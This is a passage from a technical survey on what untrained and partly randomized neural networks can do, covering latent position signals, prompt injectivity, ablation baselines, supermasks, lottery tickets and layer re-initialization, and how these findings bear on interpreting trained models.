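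An untrained model also predicts certain tokens more often than others because its final vectors lean in a common direction. Li and colleagues gave a random model with 1.2 billion parameters 10,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens each. One token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 was its top prediction 10.2% of the time. Changing the random seed changed which token this was. The effect was far weaker in a LLaMA-style architecture, where no token exceeded 0.1%.

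These preferences survive training well enough that Li and colleagues could use them to tell apart trained models that differed only in random seed. A stable property of a trained network can therefore come from its random starting weights, even when it is specific to that network.

### Position without position encodings

Most transformers receive explicit information about the order of the tokens. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) removed this information from an untrained causal transformer, fed it random vectors, and trained a small probe to predict each token's position. The probe did better than always guessing the middle of the sequence, and it improved when the transformer had more layers.

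The positional signal comes from the causal mask. With nearly uniform attention, position m averages m vectors. If these vectors are independent, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/m, so later positions have smaller attention outputs. BERT-style attention averages over the whole sequence at every position, so this signal disappears.

The residual stream also contains the token's own embedding, whose variance does not depend on position, so the proportions of embedding and attention output change with position. Layer normalization removes differences in length but not this change in proportions. With the GPT-2 settings that Chi and colleagues used, their formula implies that the first attention layer supplies over 99% of the stream's variance at position 1 and about 32% at position 512.

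The probe had two layers with a ReLU between them. With random inputs centred on zero, the average activation after the first attention layer is zero at every position, and only the spread differs. A linear probe can't use that difference, but a ReLU can turn it into a difference in average. Neighbouring positions also become harder to tell apart later in the sequence, because the variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501.

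*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) instead looks for position in the similarity of nearby embeddings. Under uniform attention and independent tokens, the averages at positions m and n, where m < n, have a cosine similarity of √(m/n) because they share m terms. The similarity is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400.

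A token's position also affects how much it influences the output. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly a small change at each input position affects the last token's final state in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The first and last positions had the most influence and the middle had the least. Removing the rotary position encoding left the pattern almost unchanged.

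The last token has a direct route through its own residual stream. Early tokens contribute to the averages at all later positions, which gives them many indirect routes. In a simplified model with two attention layers and no residual connections, a token 1% of the way through a long text has 4.6 times the average influence, one halfway through has 0.69 times, and one at 90% has 0.11 times. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) points out that all influence would eventually collapse onto the first token without residual connections, but need not with them.

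Chowdhury found the same overall shape after pretraining, with additional peaks where one document ended and another began. If an ablation has a large effect at the first position and a small one in the middle, the difference may therefore be partly due to the architecture. The additional peaks, which the untrained model lacked, are better evidence of learning.

### Different prompts keep different states

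Even a nearly collapsed network does not erase its input completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a causal transformer with random weights, any two different prompts produce different states at the last token with probability one. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to states is injective. The proof works as follows:

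1. Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly, so this distance is real-analytic too.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. To rule out the first case, find a single setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in their last token, switch off all the layers so that the state is just that token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, make one head attend almost entirely to the first difference.
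4. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution land in a set with no volume with probability zero.

Injectivity still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because a step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, apart from a set of exceptional points with zero volume, cannot flatten a region with volume into one with zero volume.

The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, so it does not cover ReLU. Rounding or giving two tokens exactly the same embedding can cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six trained language models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

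Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from one layer's hidden states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. It needs the states at all positions, not just the last.

The same reasoning applies to many of the altered networks that researchers compare. Replacing a layer's weights with random ones, or shuffling trained weights, still leaves weights with a continuous distribution. Zero-ablating one of several heads leaves a transformer with one head fewer. In all these cases, different prompts almost surely still give different states, even if the network has lost the behaviour under study.

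Injectivity is compatible with rank collapse because it sets no minimum distance between the states that different inputs produce. Two states can have a cosine similarity of 0.999999 and still differ. An injectivity theorem therefore does not show that later layers, or a probe trained on limited data, can use the difference.

### Present, readable and used

The theorem makes it necessary to separate three claims about information in a network:

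- Information is **present** in an activation if some function, however complicated, can recover it.
- It is **readable** by a given kind of probe if a probe of that kind, trained on a limited number of examples, can recover it for new inputs.
- The network **uses** it for a behaviour if changing the information inside the network changes the output in the way the behaviour requires.

Because different prompts give the last token different final states, that state contains all the information the prompt determines, including the sentence's grammatical subject and whether the sentence has an even number of letters. This is true of both random and trained networks, so the presence of information alone is not evidence of learning. Injectivity also helps explain how an unrestricted alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of a hypothesized algorithm, can match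 a random network perfectly to that algorithm.

Whether a probe can read information from activations depends on their geometry and on the probe. Given two raw bits, a linear probe cannot detect whether they differ, but it can when given the output of a wide random ReLU layer applied to them. A small nonlinear probe can read position from the activations of Chi and colleagues' untrained transformer, but the network does not use position for any task, because it has not learned one.

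Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses particular information, and even then different measurements can disagree. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) identified the 128 directions in a middle layer along which the model's loss had the largest gradients. Removing them changed Mistral-7B's predictions by only 0.06 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) and those of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 0.20 nats, although the large gradients might suggest that the models rely on these directions. Keeping only those directions changed the predictions by 5 to 10 nats in the larger models.

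The same 128 directions were not especially useful for telling prompts apart. Across ten models, they accounted for about √(128/d) of the distance between the closest prompts, where d is the model's width. This is about as much as any 128 directions would account for if the differences between prompts pointed equally in all directions. For Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096, it is about 18%.

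The results for the larger models call for some caution because Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and different halves of the sample gave different directions. The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models, where removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only those 128. Still, the example shows that a strong local gradient along a direction does not prove that the model depends on the information there.

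### How much an ablation changes a network without functions

Ablation shifts a network's output even when no component has a function, so although it is an intervention, it doesn't directly measure whether the network uses a component. The size of the shift given below is calculated from simple assumptions, not measured.

Suppose the final residual stream is a sum of n vectors of equal length that are independent and therefore, in a wide network, nearly orthogonal. Remove k of them and hold the outputs of all later layers fixed. In units of one vector's squared length, the original sum has squared length n and the remaining sum n − k. The removed vectors are orthogonal to the rest, so the inner product of the two sums is also n − k. Their cosine similarity is

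(n − k) / √(n(n − k)) = √((n − k)/n).

GPT-2 small has 25 such terms if each whole layer counts as one: the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. The cosine between the original and shortened sums is 0.98 after removing one term and 0.89 after removing five. The final normalization rescales the shortened sum, so only the change in direction affects the logits. If the unembedding is also random, the correlation between the old and new logits across the vocabulary roughly equals this cosine.

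The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose half of each component's average squared output comes from a vector that is the same for every input, roughly in line with the similarity that Li and colleagues found between sequences. Mean ablation keeps this constant part, while resampling keeps it and adds the varying part from another input:

| Ablation | Cosine after ablating 1 of 25 | Cosine after ablating 5 of 25 |
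| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Resample | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Li and Janson measure damage as the distance from the model's own normal output. This measure would count all of these shifts as damage and rank the three methods differently, even though the components have no specific function.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a random network because each layer has its own weights, but equal length is a rougher one. Alekseev's theory predicts that each block (an attention layer and an MLP) adds a roughly constant amount to the stream's variance at large depth, but the two layers within a block need not add equal amounts. If a component supplies a share s of the squared length, the cosine after zero ablation is √(1 − s), so removing a component that supplies 30% would leave a cosine of 0.84.

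Holding later layers fixed is the least realistic assumption, because in an actual run they recompute their outputs from the altered stream. For pre-norm transformers with the default weight scale of Alekseev's vision models, the theory implies that the squared size of a small change grows as roughly the 2/3 power of depth. The squared size of a change made at block 12 would grow to about 2.5 times its original value by block 48. The calculation therefore understates the effect of early ablations in such a network. But in a trained network, later layers can compensate for the missing component, as the backup heads did in the name task, which can make the shift smaller than calculated.

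## Experiments: what a random network can do when its inner weights stay fixed

A random network performs no task on its own, but researchers can make it perform one without training its inner weights. They have done this by training the output layer, the embeddings, the prompt, or a mask that deletes some of the weights. The resulting ability comes partly from the random network and partly from the training, in proportions that vary considerably between experiments.

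### Training only the readout

The oldest of these experiments fit a linear readout to the activations of random layers. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues tried this with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Zhong and Andreas (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* that a linear readout from a single random layer performed about as well as fully trained networks. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues found that changing the architecture improved performance more than training did.

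Reservoir computing applies the idea to sequences. A recurrent network with fixed random weights, the reservoir, updates its state with each input, and researchers train only a simple readout of that state. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) cites older results showing that random layers and one trained linear readout are enough for universal approximation, meaning that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

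The kernel theory explains why this works and what limits it. A readout cannot change the measure of similarity that the random layers supply, but training the embeddings can, because it changes the input to those layers.

### Training the embeddings as well

Zhong and Andreas took two-layer transformers built like GPT-2, froze the attention layers and MLPs at their random starting values, and trained only the embeddings (of tokens and of positions) and the unembedding. They used four tasks:

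- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then give the value that belongs to one of the markers.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

At width 1,024, the embeddings and unembedding made up 0.4% to 2.4% of the parameters, depending on the task. The table gives median test accuracies over ten random starts. "Random" means only the embeddings and unembedding were trainable. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, was fully trained.

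| Model | Modular addition | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, width 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Random, width 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fully trained, width 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100.0% |
| Fully trained, width 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| LSTM, width 1,024 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 53.0% | 100.0% |

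The wide random transformers solved every task. They scored higher than the fully trained model on parentheses, but Zhong and Andreas attribute the trained model's 92.3% to imperfect training settings, so the difference is little evidence that random models are better at this task.

They also tried training fewer parts at width 1,024:

| Trained parts | Modular addition | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
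| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unembedding only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Embeddings only | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100.0% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100.0% |

With only the unembedding trained, the modular addition model memorized 47.9% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. On the needle and decimal tasks, models trained this way did about as well as a transformer whose attention summed all the tokens so far (17.7% and 26.4%). That fits the theory, since attention in an untrained transformer is almost uniform.

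Trained embeddings can make attention selective even though the query and key weights never change. In a rough calculation with GPT-2's starting weights, a width of 1,024 and heads with 64 dimensions, the attention scores between unrelated vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so every token gets nearly the same weight. But training can point one token's embedding in a direction that the random query matrix amplifies, and another's in the matching direction for the key matrix. The score between those two tokens can then reach about 50. Real embeddings serve several purposes at once and will fall short of this maximum, but a score only 5 higher than another token's already gives about 150 times the attention weight.

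In the needle task, a first-layer head attends from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attends from the final query to the corresponding value. This pattern resembles an induction head, a mechanism in trained language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that induction heads also form when only the query and key weights are frozen. In the modular addition task, the number embeddings form circles, as they do in fully trained models. A circle suits this task because adding remainders is like adding angles.

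Ablating the second-layer head in the needle task would presumably destroy the model's ability to find the value, even though training never changed that head's weights. The ablation result would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head had learned to retrieve values, since training changed the embeddings instead.

### Where embedding training falls short

Zhong and Andreas also tried a task with no pattern to discover. They assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained two-layer models of width 128 to reproduce the assignments. The fully trained model got 80.5% right, and the random one got 4.5%. The fully trained model had 2.5 times as many trainable parameters but stored 18 times as much information, or 2.88 bits per trainable parameter compared with 0.41 for the random model.

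Ordinary text, which requires both rules and memorized facts, gave a result in between. On the TinyStories collection, a random transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32 with about 0.7 million. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense. Random models with two layers did better than those with four.

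Zhong and Andreas explain these results by *subspace selection*. In their account, the trained embeddings steer the activations into a small set of directions, a subspace, in which the random layers already compute roughly what the task requires. A wide network has many candidate subspaces. The algorithmic tasks need only small ones, and Zhong and Andreas construct a two-layer transformer of width 6 that performs modular addition.

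Their measurements of the activations support this only in part. In the random modular addition model, the ten leading directions accounted for 64% of the variance after the first layer, compared with 22% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was not confined to a few neurons. On the other three tasks, however, the fully trained models concentrated more of their variance in ten directions than the random models did, so low-dimensional activations are not unique to random networks.

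Their imitation experiment is more convincing. They took random transformers, again training only the embeddings and unembedding, and taught them to reproduce the outputs of small target transformers with random weights. The error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32, even for random transformers of width 512. Fully trained transformers did much better.

Width does not guarantee success either. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen random transformer of width 5,376 did worse on copying and addition than frozen layers from the trained model Gemma 4 31B. On a task based on Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on its two neighbours, the random version's training loss stayed at chance for 50,000 steps.

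Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, worked out how much width is enough in theory for transformers with only attention layers and no residual connections. If such a network is wide enough, then with probability one its random weights allow it to simulate every transformer of the same kind with the same number of layers and heads, up to a given smaller width. Only the embedding changes from one target to the next. Liu and colleagues compare the embedding to a program because it encodes the target's weights.

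For targets with L layers, H heads per layer (at least two), heads of dimension d and a width of w, a random network of width

2dH(H^L − 1)/(H − 1) + wH^L

is sufficient. The factor H^L appears because information can take H^L routes through the network, using one head per layer, and the construction reserves separate room in the embedding for each. To simulate any two-layer transformer with two heads of dimension 16 and a width of 32, a random network needs a width of 320. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small, H^L is about 9 trillion. Liu and colleagues also proved a lower bound for methods that reproduce the target's attention patterns: the width must be at least about H^(L/2), which is 3 million in this case. GPT-2 small has a width of 768. The theorem therefore makes sense of success with two layers but says little about a random network with the size and depth of a real language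 model.

### Training only the prompt

Hsu and Lai left even the embeddings random. Their transformer has one single-head attention layer, and all its weights are Gaussian random numbers. They choose only a *soft prompt*, a sequence of vectors placed before the input that need not correspond to any words. They proved that, for almost every draw of the weights, the network can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if given the right soft prompt for that function.

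The proof makes attention imitate a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This method predicts f(x) as a weighted average of known values yᵢ at points xᵢ, with larger weights for nearby points:

f(x) ≈ Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²).

The number h sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. Attention is also an average weighted by exponentials, so the two can be matched term by term:

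1. Use one prompt vector pᵢ for each known point.
2. Expand the exponent into x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h² − ‖x‖²/2h². The last term is the same for every i and cancels in the ratio. What remains is a linear function of x plus a constant.
3. With the weights fixed, the attention score between the input x and the vector pᵢ is also a linear function of x plus a constant, and its coefficients depend linearly on pᵢ. Choose pᵢ so that the two expressions agree and so that the network reads out yᵢ from this position. For inputs with k coordinates, that makes k + 2 linear equations, which random weights almost surely allow pᵢ to satisfy if it has enough entries.
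4. The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term. Raise all the prompt's scores by the same constant to make this term negligible.

A longer prompt gives a better approximation, but the extra length needed grows with the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. For functions without abrupt changes, halving the error bound takes four times as many prompt vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions and 64 times as many if they vary in ten.

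Here the random layer's contribution is easy to separate from the prompt's. The random layer can compare an input with stored points and average the stored values. The prompt supplies everything specific to the function, including the values yᵢ themselves, so a different function needs a different prompt.

### Training only a mask

A mask sets some of a network's weights to zero and leaves the rest at their random values. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) discovered that masking alone can make an untrained network more accurate. They were studying an earlier finding that some sparse parts of an untrained network can be trained on their own to full accuracy. They trained a network, noted which weights ended up large, and kept only those weights in the untrained network. Without further training, the masked network classified handwritten digits (MNIST) with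 nearly 40% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

They called such masks supermasks and improved them in two ways. First, they kept only weights that ended up large and had not changed sign during training. Second, they optimized the mask directly for the task while keeping the weights frozen. The table shows the best accuracy from each approach. Conv2, Conv4 and Conv6 are small convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

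| Network | Mask derived from trained weights | Optimized mask | Trained weights, no mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

These best results mostly came from networks in which every weight in a layer had the same size and only the signs were random.

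Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a form of training. They found that in ordinary pruning, fixing the deleted weights at zero worked better than fixing them at their starting values. They suspected that training had already been moving most of these weights towards zero, so deletion completed the change. To test this, they set deleted weights to zero only if training had moved them towards zero, and left the rest at their starting values. This did as well as the standard method when they deleted few weights and better when they deleted many. The reverse rule did worse than deleting at random.

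Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled the search up to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. Each weight has a score, and the network uses only the weights with the top scores in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores but never the weights. It also updates the scores of unused weights, so they can return. In a random Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million weights, the algorithm found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of images correctly. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

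Accuracy depends on the distribution of the random weights. The 73.3% came from weights of equal magnitude with random signs, while Gaussian weights with the same variance gave 67.95%. The best fraction of weights to keep was between 30% and 70% on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half the weights remain. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network, which gave them more random weights to choose from, while keeping the subnetwork the same size.

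*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) applied masks to translation, reusing one random layer at every depth with a different mask each time. On a German–English task, the masked network scored 29.45 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 34.66 for a trained transformer. With pretrained embeddings and twice the width, it reached 34.14. Networks with separate random weights for each layer did no better than those that reused one layer. Because the reused layers differ only in their masks, any specialization among them must come from the masks.

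### Why a good mask exists

According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that matches a trained network without any training. The proofs rely on the large number of subsets that even a small set of numbers has. For example, a set of 20 random numbers has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, most of the subset sums fall within a range a few units wide. The sums are so dense near the middle of this range that at least one is typically within a few millionths of a target such as 0.3. The closest single number among the 20 would typically miss by about 0.05.

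Each additional random weight doubles the number of subsets and so roughly halves the error. Approximating a target to within ε therefore takes a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε), compared with about 1/ε if only the single best weight is used.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a theorem about networks. Its method imitates a connection of weight w with many small paths through a layer of random ReLU neurons. A path that enters a neuron with weight a and leaves it with weight b multiplies the signal by ab. The mask keeps a set of paths whose products add up to w, with separate sets for positive and negative inputs because ReLU passes only positive values. Repeating this for every connection imitates any network of width d and depth l, to within an error ε, using a masked random network that has depth 2l and is wider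 only by a factor proportional to log(dl/ε). An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues approximated each weight with a single random one and needed a width proportional to d⁵l².

Pensia and colleagues also carried out the construction. They trained a two-layer network to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST and approximated each of its 397,000 weights by a subset of about 21 random numbers. The rebuilt network had the same accuracy, but the search for subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 cores. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The theorem therefore does not explain why edge-popup finds good masks so easily.

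*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to attention. An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so masks on two random matrices need to reproduce only one target matrix. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Masked random attention can therefore approximate any target attention layer without extra layers, and the error does not grow with the length of the text. The theorem also covers whole transformers, but only those without normalization.

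Otsuka and colleagues then optimized masks for random GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text. They multiplied the random query and key weights by about 2.8, which makes attention scores eight times larger. The masked models became clearly better, and their loss approached that of trained models. Larger scores may help because an untrained network's attention is nearly uniform, and a mask that only deletes weights has limited ability to sharpen it.

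The most recent version, from *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026), covers weights stored with limited precision, as on a real computer. The masked network can then reproduce the target exactly if it has enough random weights for each target weight, and the number needed is proportional to the number of bits in the target weight.

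### Does the random network contain the algorithm?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training and need only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. Part of this is well supported. In the needle task, the embedding assigns each token a vector without regard to the others, and the unembedding reads a single position. Only the random layers can link a marker to its value, so they must perform part of the computation. The architecture also matters, since a fully trained LSTM scored only 53.0% on decimal addition.

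The number of trained parameters can also be small. Training token embeddings and an unembedding with 8,192 numbers in total was enough for 100% accuracy on parenthesis balancing. But the task is easy, which weakens this evidence. A readout alone reached 92.3%, and the transformer that only summed its tokens reached 97.3%.

Random networks succeeded only when they were much wider than the algorithm requires. Modular addition fits comfortably in a width of 16, where full training reached 97.2%, but the random network of that width scored 1.3%. If random networks contained the algorithm in the ordinary sense, that width should have been enough. The result is what one would expect if training selects from a supply of random computations that has to be large before it includes a suitable one.

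The memorization task isolates what training contributes. Random weights cannot contain an arbitrary list of assignments generated after the weights were set, so all 107,000 bits that the random transformer stored came from training. In the language experiment, the frozen layers hindered the random model more than they helped, since it needed about 14 times as many trainable parameters as a fully trained model with the same loss.

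When a random transformer is wide enough for the universality theorem to apply, saying that it "contains" a particular algorithm means almost nothing. It can simulate every transformer of a given size, including one that adds correctly and one that always gets the sum wrong. The embedding, rather than the fixed inner weights, determines which one it simulates.

Pensia and colleagues proved a lower bound that quantifies this for masks. Suppose the targets are all the linear maps from d inputs to d outputs. Each map has d² weights, and at precision ε each weight has roughly 1/ε distinguishable values, so there are about (1/ε)^(d²) different targets. A random network with P weights has 2^P masks. To have a mask for every target, P must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε), which is also the number of bits needed to write down the target's weights. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 66,000 bits.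 Specifying the right mask therefore takes as much information as describing the target directly.

So the random network provides general operations, such as comparing tokens, moving information between positions and multiplying features, which can be enough for a small algorithm if the inputs are suitably encoded. The search adds what is specific to each task, and it contributes least for simple rules in wide networks and most for arbitrary facts.

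### Choosing what to remove fits a function

A supermask is a set of zero ablations. Applying one to a random network can raise its accuracy on MNIST from 10% to 98%, with nothing added and the remaining weights unchanged. Choosing what to ablate can therefore create a behaviour, and the number of available choices limits how much a search can create.

That number can be very large. The MNIST network has about 266,000 weights, so its mask has 266,000 yes-or-no choices, or 266,000 bits. Writing down the labels of all 55,000 training images takes only about 183,000 bits. For the Wide ResNet-50, choosing 30% of 69 million weights amounts to about 61 million bits.

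Circuit searches usually select whole heads or connections between components, which gives them far less freedom than selecting individual weights. Selecting 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, as Conmy and colleagues' algorithm did, takes about 700 bits to specify, and selecting 26 of its 144 heads takes about 95. The guarantees for random networks also weaken when a mask must remove larger units. Pensia and colleagues delete individual weights, not neurons, and *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) requires polynomial rather than logarithmic extra size for structured masks. The subset-sum theorems therefore do not imply that a search over heads can produce whatever behaviour a researcher chooses.

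Still, 700 bits is a lot of freedom if a researcher judges the circuit on a few hundred prompts with two possible answers each. A trained model's components also do far more than random weights, so a search may need fewer choices to assemble a working circuit.

Testing the circuit on new prompts can reveal that the search merely fitted the original prompts, but it can't establish that the full network used the circuit. The supermasks were accurate on images not used in the search, even though the intact random networks could not classify images. Success on new prompts also doesn't show that only one circuit would work. *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) notes that the same random network can contain several different accurate subnetworks.

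An intact random network performs at chance, so if it performs the task once masked, the mask created the behaviour. Researchers who optimize masks to find circuits in trained models cannot use this check, because the intact model already performs the task, perhaps through a different mechanism. Ablating a single part chosen in advance avoids this problem because it involves no search.

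## Experiments: randomizing part of a trained network

Researchers can also randomize the weights in one part of a trained network. If the network still works, what they can conclude depends on when they randomized that part, which random values they used and how the rest of the network responded.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers, then replaced the weights of one layer at a time with either their initial values (re-initialization) or new random values (re-randomization), without further training. In the 2022 version of their paper, they call a layer robust if re-initializing it does little harm, and critical if doing so raises the error to roughly the level of random guessing.

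Their simplest network, trained to recognize MNIST digits, had three fully connected layers of 256 neurons and a final classifier. Fresh random weights in any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, but restoring a layer's original random weights (re-initialization) did serious damage only in the first layer. The later layers became more robust as the network got wider, though less clearly on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. In VGG networks, which are deeper convolutional classifiers without skip connections, more layers were critical, again mostly the early ones.

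The two operations probably differ so much because the layers learn together. A trained layer's weights are its starting weights plus a change, and the next layer has adapted to what each neuron in the trained layer responds to. Suppose the change is independent of the starting weights and 0.3 times their size. Restoring the starting weights then gives pre-activations whose correlation with the trained ones is 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or 0.96, and the correlation is still 0.96 after ReLU. With fresh weights, the correlation is 0 before ReLU and 0.32 after it, entirely because ReLU outputs have a positive mean.

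Kernel theory predicts that the re-randomized layer keeps inputs about as similar to each other as its initial weights did. A readout fitted to the layer's activations could use them, but the trained next layer has weights tuned to a particular feature at each neuron, and those neurons now compute something else.

However, closeness to the starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used two measures of how far each layer had moved during training, and neither clearly predicted which layers were critical.

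ResNets tolerated both re-initialization and re-randomization much better. Their critical layers were spread through the network, often in the first block of a stage, where the skip connection changes the size of the signal. Elsewhere, blocks that survived re-initialization also survived re-randomization. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection carries most of the signal past these blocks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error rate after re-initializing one block, calculated over all blocks except the first in each stage.

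| Network and images | Fully trained | One block re-initialized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% ± 1.38 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% ± 0.39 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% ± 5.36 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% ± 1.55 |

The clearest result on re-randomization comes from a side experiment on adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues took a network with four stages of four blocks and gave one block in each stage random weights, choosing the blocks again each time they ran the network. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

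*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) repeated the re-initialization test on single convolutional layers of an 18-layer ResNet, with similar results. Re-initializing most layers had little effect, but a few were critical.

Layers that can be re-initialized one at a time with little effect usually can't all be re-initialized together. When Zhang and colleagues re-initialized all the individually robust layers at once, the deeper networks performed badly. With a better choice of layers, such as every other block, they could reset about half the layers of a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10. The single-layer results therefore don't identify a set of layers that a network can do without together. Either the layers can compensate for one another, or each reset causes a small error and the errors accumulate.

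### Language models are less forgiving in places

The closest recent experiments suggest that transformers behave only partly like ResNets, even though they too have a residual stream.

*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from weight matrices in which groups of weights share a value. The experiments replaced the shared values in a single matrix with random ones, leaving the groups intact. If the new values kept the order of the old ones, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1.1 times its normal level for matrices in the middle and late layers. When the order was lost, perplexity could rise much further, reaching 2,260 after random replacement in layer 1 of an instruction-tuned Llama model and 665,943 after a change of order in layer 28 of SmolLM2.

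SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about the same number. The altered model's perplexity was far higher, so it was assigning high probability to wrong tokens. Lost information alone cannot explain this. The random matrix must also have added something harmful to the residual stream, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe for ablation.

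Randomization does less damage in some other models and tasks. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) randomized single layers of DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to label names in text. One of the two randomization schemes had virtually no effect when applied to the later layers.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) instead measures how much a layer contributes to later learning. A model trained on 100 million words of English had an advantage over a random model when both were then trained on new data. Re-randomizing its first layer before this training removed 70% of the advantage. But copying only the trained first layer into a random model recovered 14% of it, and copying only six attention heads that form an induction circuit recovered 15%. Copying both recovered 79%, compared with 37% for the first layer and six randomly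 chosen heads.

So the first layer's value depended largely on the heads that used it. Randomizing one part measures what the rest of the network loses without it, which can be far more than the part could achieve alone.

### Parts that stay random throughout training

A network can also learn with some of its weights fixed at random values from the start. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* compares a standard Llama-style transformer with three altered versions:

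- **Frozen-QK** keeps the query and key weights at their random starting values and trains everything else.
- **Frozen-MLP** does the same with the MLP weights.
- **MixiT** replaces attention with a fixed random mixing of positions, which is the same for every input, and trains the other weights.

The table gives accuracy, except in the last two rows, which give log perplexity (lower is better). In the k-hop task, the model repeatedly looks up which token followed the last occurrence of the current one.

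| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
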